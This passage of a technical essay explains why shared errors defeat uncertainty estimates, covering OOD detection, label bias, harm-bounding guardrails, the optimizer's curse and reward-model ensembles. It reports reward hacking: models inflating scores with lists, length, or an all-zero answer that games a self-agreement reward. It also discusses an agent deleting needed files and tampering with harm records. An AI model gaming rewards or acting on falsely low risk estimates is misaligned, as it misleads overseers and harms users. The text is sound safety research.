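- Some classifier in the model class has a low error on both.
- The change is a covariate shift, so each input has the same label probabilities in both.

They prove that learning can fail if either of the first two assumptions is missing, even when the others hold. The worlds with the two curves show how it can fail when training and test inputs are not similar. In each world, the same curve applies in training and testing, so covariate shift holds, and a model class that includes both curves has a member that is right everywhere. The learner still cannot tell which curve is right.

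A common remedy gives more weight to training points that resemble the test inputs. Ben David and colleagues show that this can greatly improve results on one task and badly worsen them on another, although the two tasks look identical in the data the learner sees.

If the distributions overlap enough, a guarantee is possible. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a bound from earlier work on the subject. For a classifier ĥ chosen from n training examples, with high probability,

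$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat h) \le \min_{h} R_{\text{test}}(h) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left|f_{\text{train}}(x) - f_{\text{test}}(x)\right| + 2\,d$$

R_test is the error rate on the test distribution, v measures the complexity of the model class, and C is a constant. f_train and f_test give the correct labels in the training and test distributions, and d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two input distributions give to the same set of inputs. If 10% of test inputs lie outside the training support and the rest are distributed as in training, d is 0.1 and the last term adds 20 percentage points to the possible error rate. If half lie outside, it adds 100 points, so the bound no longer limits the error rate.

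Stronger assumptions don't always make the problem practical. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even with very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings they describe, most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them much easier to collect.

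### Can a detector learn to recognise new inputs?

An out-of-distribution detector only decides whether an input comes from outside the training distribution, such as from a class the classifier has never seen. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when an algorithm can learn to do this from labelled examples of known classes alone. They call the task learnable if an algorithm approaches the performance of the best classifier in its hypothesis class as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration.

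If every combination of known and unknown data is allowed, the task is not learnable unless all the classifiers in the class mark exactly the same inputs as unknown. This is because the two kinds of data may overlap, so the same input can belong to either.

Learning to detect unknown inputs can remain impossible even if they never overlap with known ones. Fang and colleagues prove this for classes of classifiers that have limited complexity, contain for each input a classifier that marks it as unknown, and set no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept as known. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

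Detecting unknown data is still learnable in some settings. If the inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible training distributions, it is learnable exactly when, for each training distribution, a single classifier can be nearly the best on both the known data and every kind of unknown data that may accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector will work everywhere, but detection can succeed when the unknown images differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style.

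Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic. When they replaced uniform learnability with a weaker, non-uniform requirement, several negative results became positive. This improves the prospects for recognising unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't affect the argument from the two worlds, because even a perfect detector would mark x = 2 as unfamiliar in both.

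### What detectors measure in practice

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual detectors don't directly measure whether an input is unfamiliar. Some measure how far an input's features (the network's internal description of it) are from those of the training data. Others measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to choose.

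Both measures can fail because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. A detector based on feature distance had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

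They also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, detectors based on label uncertainty accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. The same detectors assigned high uncertainty to familiar photographs that contained several objects, because more than one label was correct.

Epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting inputs from new classes as the training set grows. In a Bayesian version of a three-class classifier, adding data from the familiar classes narrowed the posterior and worsened detection, until it was little better than with a single fitted model. The added data reduced uncertainty about the weights, but it did not make inputs from a new class any more familiar.

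Several remedies helped only in part:

- Training on examples of outliers improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.
- An extra class for "anything else" worked only for outliers like those used in training. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers, recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice.
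- Larger networks with more training data did better. Even so, on one difficult set of new classes, the features of the largest network left an error of over 5% for a classifier trained directly to separate known from unknown images.

Models that estimate the density of the training inputs have a different weakness. Suppose the familiar inputs follow N(0, 1) and the unfamiliar ones N(2, 1). The familiar density is equally low at −2 and 2, so a detector that uses only this density treats both points alike. But if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, an input at 2 is about 7 times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while an input at −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar. Telling the two points apart requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar distribution.

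### Does smoothness justify the detectors?

Despite these failures, detectors often work reasonably well, as Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge. The best explanation is that the real world is usually smoother than the worst cases in the proofs. If similar inputs have similar outcomes, a model is more likely to be wrong far from its training data, and distance is a sensible warning. In its simplest form, the assumption is that the true curve f changes by at most L per unit of input:

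$$|f(x) - f(x_0)| \le L\,|x - x_0|$$

The parabola has a height of 1 at x = 1, the edge of the support. If the analyst knows that its slope never exceeds L = 4 in magnitude between 0 and 2, its height at x = 2 must lie between −3 and 5. This range is wide, but it contains the true height of 4 and is a good reason to distrust the line's narrow interval there. If the analyst instead estimated L from the training data, the estimate would be about 2, because the slope never exceeds 2 between 0 and 1. The range at x = 2 would then be −1 to 3, which excludes the true height. The assumption is useful only if L also limits the slope outside the support.

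Even when smoothness makes distance informative, a detector flags unfamiliar inputs whether or not the model's predictions on them are wrong. Suppose that 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, and that the model is wrong on 30% of these and on 5% of the familiar ones. A perfect detector flags all the unfamiliar inputs and no others, so 70% of its flags fall on correct predictions. It catches errors on 3% of all inputs and misses errors on another 4.5%, so it finds only 40% of the errors.

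Whether those flags on correct predictions matter depends on the application. Li and colleagues point out that users often want a classifier to handle noisy images or scans from another hospital correctly, and that designers build networks to give the same answer despite such changes. The better a network does this, the harder it is to tell from its predictions that the input has changed. A detector is still useful for choosing which inputs to label next, and the predictions can then be checked against those labels.

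### Errors in the labels

The argument from two worlds also applies to labels. Suppose a balance shows 10.2 grams for an object. In world A the balance is accurate, but in world B it always reads 0.2 grams too high, so the object weighs 10.0 grams. If every reading in the training and test sets comes from this balance, and every object in world B is 0.2 grams lighter than its counterpart in world A, the two worlds produce identical data. Any method therefore flags the model's predicted weights as wrong with the same probability a in both worlds. Its false-alarm rate in world A is a and its miss rate in world B is 1 − a, so the two rates again add up to 1.

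An error in the balance used to weigh the training examples can affect every input in the support. A large test set weighed on the same balance only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Conformal intervals calibrated on those measurements also miss the error, because they cover the balance's readings rather than the true weights.

Repeated labels also can't reveal an error that all the annotators share. If annotators always label huskies as wolves, both labels for every husky are "wolf", so a model trained on pairs of labels estimates that its error is zero. That estimate is correct because Johnson and colleagues define the true probability as the share of annotators who would give each label, but it doesn't measure how often the annotators are right.

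Random mistakes, such as an annotator occasionally pressing the wrong key, show up as disagreement between repeated labels. The harmful mistakes are those that annotators or instruments make in the same way each time.

Revealing these shared errors requires a measurement whose errors have a different cause, such as a certified reference weight for the balance or a genetic test for the dogs. A few comparisons are often enough. If the balance and an accurate second instrument each have random errors of 0.1 grams, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 0.14 grams. The average difference over ten objects has a standard error of 0.045 grams, which makes a bias of 0.2 grams easy to see. But if the same technician set up both instruments with the same faulty weight, both could have the same bias, and comparing them would not reveal it.

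Label errors are worth checking first, because the tests for the other three kinds of error rely on correct labels.

| Where the shared error lies | Example | Evidence that can reveal it | What that evidence relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the support, with reliable labels | The straight line at x = 0 | More labels, especially from suspect regions | Enough labels in the region where the model fails |
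| Inside the support, but looks like noise | Clear X-rays that all get a forecast of 50% | Two or more labels per input | Labels that are independent of one another |
| Outside the support | The straight line at x = 2 | Labelled data from a second distribution, or an intervention | New data that include the inputs of interest |
| In the labels themselves | A balance that reads 0.2 grams too high | An independent measurement | A second method that does not share the bias |

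## Using the estimate to limit the risk of an action

An AI system can use an uncertainty estimate to decide whether to act, for instance by going ahead only if the estimated probability of harm is below 1%. The estimate then has to be accurate for each action, not just on average, because a single mistake can do irreversible harm, such as deleting a database. The inputs are also no longer a random sample, because the system chooses actions partly for their low estimated risk. Both conditions make an error shared by all the candidate models more dangerous.

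### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a rule that blocks an action if its risk may be too high. The guardrail uses a list of theories. Each theory τ describes how the data arise and gives a probability of harm, h(τ), for an action in its context. Averaging these probabilities over the posterior can hide a high probability of harm under a theory with little weight, so the guardrail searches for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

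For independent data, the guardrail selects the theory τ̃ with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. Suppose theory A has weight 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.01, while theory B has weight 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.5. The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the guardrail uses B's harm probability of 0.5. The posterior average is only 0.059.

Once there are enough data, the true theory τ\* has the largest posterior weight, and then

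$$p(\tau^* \mid D)\, h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; p(\tilde\tau \mid D)\, h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; p(\tau^* \mid D)\, h(\tau^*)$$

The first inequality holds because no theory has more weight than τ\*, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by p(τ\* | D) gives h(τ\*) ≤ h(τ̃), so the true probability of harm is no higher than the guardrail's figure. The result does not specify how much data is enough.

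An agent's data are rarely independent, because its earlier results influence its later actions. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The guardrail uses the highest harm probability in this set, I_α. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then

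$$\Pr\Big(h(\tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in I_\alpha} h(\tau) \ \text{ at all times}\Big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The proof uses the fact that 1/p(τ\* | D) never increases on average when τ\* generates the data. By a standard inequality, the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight, and the theory stays in the set if α is below that value. If the prior weight is 0.01 and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005.

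### When no theory contains the mechanism

Both proofs assume that the true theory has positive prior weight, as Bengio and colleagues state. If its prior weight is zero, its posterior weight is always zero, so the first proof divides by zero and no positive α is small enough for the second. The bound for independent data then limits only the harm probability under the KL-closest theory, which can be far below the true harm probability.

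An agent might free disk space by deleting files that look unused. Its theories disagree about many things, but each gives a deletion a 0.001 probability of destroying needed data. For one type of file the true probability is 0.3, because a year-end accounting program often reads such files, and no theory includes that program. The highest harm probability in the set is 0.001 whatever the value of α, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.01 allows the deletion. Over 100 deletions of this type of file, an average of 30 would be harmful, compared with the 0.1 implied by the theories.

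The agent may not notice the damage either. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate an agent's environment, points out that deleting a file can change the environment without producing informative output. Even if the agent observes the harm, its posterior does not change, because every theory gave that harm the same probability. However, if three or more of ten deletions were harmful, a predictive check would reject all the theories, because each gives that outcome a probability of about one in eight million.

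The guardrail works if the analyst thinks of the mechanism in advance. Suppose a theory with a harm probability of 0.3 gets a prior weight of 0.01, a theory with a harm probability of 0.001 gets the remaining 0.99, and α is just under 0.0005. The guardrail then blocks the deletion before there are any data. If the agent tries deletions on backed-up files, the 0.3 theory leaves the set after nine harmless deletions. If that theory is true, nine harmless deletions in a row happen 4% of the time, within the 5% that the guarantee allows.

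A similar argument applies to faults in the record of harm. One theory may describe when harm occurs, and another when the system records it. Both fit the data equally well until the recording fails, so a small α keeps both. If the theory of when harm occurs also counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, provided that both theories had prior weight.

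Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten options, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. The true reward rule was one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so the theories always included it. A very small α prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging over the posterior. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 0.1 per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

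### Why a search makes shared errors worse

A system that compares many actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value it overestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that are all worth zero and whose estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1, an example quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the decision-maker should expect the chosen option to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate.

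Averaging over an ensemble removes only the part of this effect that comes from errors that members don't share. Suppose every action has a true value of zero, each member's error has variance 1, and half of that variance comes from an error that all members share for that action. The table shows the average overestimate for the chosen action.

| Actions compared | 5 members | 100 members | 100 members with no shared error |
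|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1.94 | 1.78 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.98 | 2.74 | 0.39 |

When the errors are normally distributed, the differences between ensemble members are independent of their average. The members therefore disagree no more about the chosen action than about a random one, so their spread does not help identify a bad choice. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* adds that an error shared by all members harms the choice only when it varies between options. A search can then find the options where the error is largest.

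Approving an action is also a form of selection. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers changes that each make a system worse by e, where the effect is measured with a normal error of standard deviation e. If the system accepts only changes with a positive measured effect, the average measured improvement among accepted changes is about 0.53e.

Holding out data does not solve the problem if the model is wrong. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities so that no policy could raise employment above random assignment. The usual method of evaluating a policy with a model's predictions still showed gains of about 60%. They also prove that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, past assignments were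 random, and the policy is chosen on one sample and evaluated on another. Two misspecified models trained on separate samples can make the same error, so evaluating the policy with the second model can't be relied on to reveal the error in the first. Evaluating the policy with actual outcomes from randomised past decisions that match it avoids this problem, though the estimates can be very noisy.

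### Reward-model ensembles

Developers often train a language model to maximise the score of a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Reward hacking occurs when the language model raises this score without giving better answers. Two studies from 2023 tested ensembles as a defence and reached different conclusions.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, on the gold model's preferences. In some runs, 25% of the preference labels were wrong. They then optimised a language model for the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, or its average score minus a penalty for disagreement between members.

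When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In this test, the plain average showed reward hacking when the labels were noisy, but the lowest-score and penalty rules never did. With reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

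In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences and more varied ensembles. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds and trained five reward models from each, giving 25 for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data but often disagreed about the answers that optimisation produced. For summaries of online posts, the table shows how often a larger reward model rated the answer chosen with each method above one from the original language model.

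| Reward used to choose the answer | Share preferred to the original |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five from the same pretrained model | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretrained models | 90% |

The ensembles still failed when every member rewarded the same flaw. Training a helpful assistant raised the share of answers in list form to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of errors. Because all the members gave these changes high scores, no rule for combining the scores could have prevented them.

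The two studies are compatible. Coste and colleagues showed that caution helps when a fault affects only some ensemble members, as can easily happen with random label noise. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors caused by what the members had in common.

More recent work supports the second finding. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school mathematics, with a reward based on how likely an evaluator was to call the answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but collapsed with longer training while the reward kept rising. Averaging four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Outside evidence helped more than the extra evaluators. Showing the evaluator the true answer in 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse, and showing it in 10%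 kept accuracy stable.

Rewarding agreement directly can fail completely. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded when its answer to a question matched the most common answer among its own attempts. It learned to give 0 as the final answer to every problem, even when its reasoning had reached the right solution, and received full reward.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* found a modest benefit from using several evaluators. In one test, four evaluators reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. In another, where systems chose among 32 answers to mathematics problems, using five evaluators instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement did not do detectably better than averaging the scores.

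*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking, but the proof assumes that the average is close to the true reward on the original model's outputs. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that cautious training on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when the model later learns from new interactions.

### Disagreement penalties in planning

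A planner can use a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state and reward after each action, to compare plans without trying them. If the model learned from a fixed dataset, the planner may favour actions outside the data because the model wrongly predicts high rewards there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual defence, which MOPO and MOReL introduced in similar forms in 2020. The planner replaces the predicted reward r with

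$$\tilde r(s, a) = r(s, a) - \lambda\, u(s, a)$$

where u measures the model's uncertainty about action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 2, plan A has a predicted reward of 10 with u = 3, and plan B has 7 with u = 0.5. Plan A scores 4 and plan B scores 6, so the planner takes B. But if plan C crosses thin ice that every member treats as solid ground, it may have a predicted reward of 10 with u = 0.2. It scores 9.6 and wins.

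The quantity u does not always measure disagreement. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows MOPO's design by training seven networks and keeping the five most accurate. Its u is the largest noise level that any of the five predicts, so five networks that predict different outcomes, each with little noise, would get a small penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted the penalty as aleatoric, epistemic or both. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the variance between members at each step of an imagined plan. It proves that, under certain conditions, this variance stays above zero outside the training data, but the variance can still be much smaller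 than the error.

Language-model agents now use similar methods. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes models that simulate the results of several possible actions from models that check a proposed action before the agent carries it out. *MLE-World* (2026), for example, predicts what a machine-learning program will output before anyone runs it. Its uncertainty score is the total probability it gives to all outcomes except the most likely one. Its training data includes failed runs, because a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where the agent most needs the prediction. An agent that checks for harm also needs examples of harmful actions, which are usually rare.

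A good prediction also has to change the agent's choice. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents with access to a simulator hesitated, over-analysed and misinterpreted the results.

### Worst-case choice over sets of probabilities

Some methods do not require any single hypothesis to be true. They describe the world by a set C of probability distributions and rate an action by its lowest expected value over the set:

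$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_C[f] = \min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[f]$$

The agent takes the action with the highest such value. If the true distribution is in C, the action's true expected value is at least this high. The set can leave open whatever the analyst does not know. For example, the analyst can state that the probability of harm from deleting such a file is between 0 and 0.4 without describing the accounting program.

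Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, turns this idea into a theory of learning. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent can give the hypotheses prior weights and assume the worst case within each. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that specify one action for each situation and a lower limit on its expected value, with no constraint on what happens after other actions. Such a hypothesis can be true while leaving out most of the world. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves limits on how much an agent loses while it learns about hypotheses of this general kind.

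The update rule differs from Bayes' rule. Each element of a hypothesis rates a plan by

$$a(f) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight and b is a fixed amount. After an observation, Bayes' rule drops the outcomes that did not happen. The infra-Bayesian rule adds their expected value to b. Without that term, the worst case could change after the observation and lead the agent to abandon a plan that was best from the start. If every hypothesis contains just one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

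*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. The agent chose between two options that paid off with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better-paying option could also cause a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agent assigned a prior probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent always planned for the worse of the two kinds of world.

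| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median loss relative to the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The experiment shows that worst-case choice protects against a bad prior. It doesn't test whether worst-case choice protects against a mechanism missing from the agents' hypotheses, because both agents had the risky world among theirs. The agent also handles only small problems with a few possible outcomes, and Aryal and colleagues leave larger ones for future work.

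Worst-case choice still assumes that the truth lies inside one of the sets. If the analyst of the file-deleting agent is sure that the probability of harm is between 0.0005 and 0.002, the worst case is 0.002 and the agent deletes the file, even if the true probability is higher. Taking the lowest score among five reward models has the same weakness, since all five scores may be too high. Worst-case choice has an advantage over a Bayesian posterior because a vague statement is easier to get right than a complete theory.

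### What caution costs

A set wide enough to be safe can also rule out almost every action. In the safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse option 99 times and losing 0.4 each time. A set that includes every probability of harm from 0 to 1 is certain to contain the true one, but an agent using it would never act if harm is worse than doing nothing.

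Suppose a successful deletion has a value of 1 and a harmful one has a value of -100. If the probability of harm is 0.001, refusing gives up an average of about 0.9 per deletion. If the probability is 0.3, refusing avoids an average loss of 29.3. Refusing is therefore better on average if more than about 3% of the file types that look safe have a hidden problem that raises the probability of harm to 0.3. The agent can't estimate that percentage from its training data, so it has to come from past incidents or from people who know the system.

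Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some theories that fit all the data may predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions. An agent that works with people can also ask for approval of an action it would otherwise refuse, which disrupts the work much less than abandoning the task.

### Before an action that cannot be undone

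A high estimate of risk is a good reason to stop, but a low one is not enough to go ahead. Before a low estimate authorises an irreversible action, its user should work through these steps:

1. Try to make the action reversible, for example with a backup, a delay or a small trial. If that works, the estimate has less to prove.
2. List the ways in which the action could cause harm, with help from people who know the system, and check that at least one candidate model contains each of them. If a mechanism is missing, add it or refuse the action.
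3. Look for observed outcomes of similar actions under similar conditions, with harm measured independently of the model. To support a risk limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent cases without harm.
4. Find out how many actions the system compared, and whether the same estimate both chose the action and approved it. If so, check the chosen action with a method that has different sources of error.
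5. Add up the risk over all the times the system will use the permission. To keep the total below 1% over 25 actions, each must have a risk of at most 0.04%.
6. Compare the cost of refusing with the cost of the worst harm on the list. If the harm is much worse and any earlier step remains unresolved, leave the decision to a person who can investigate further.
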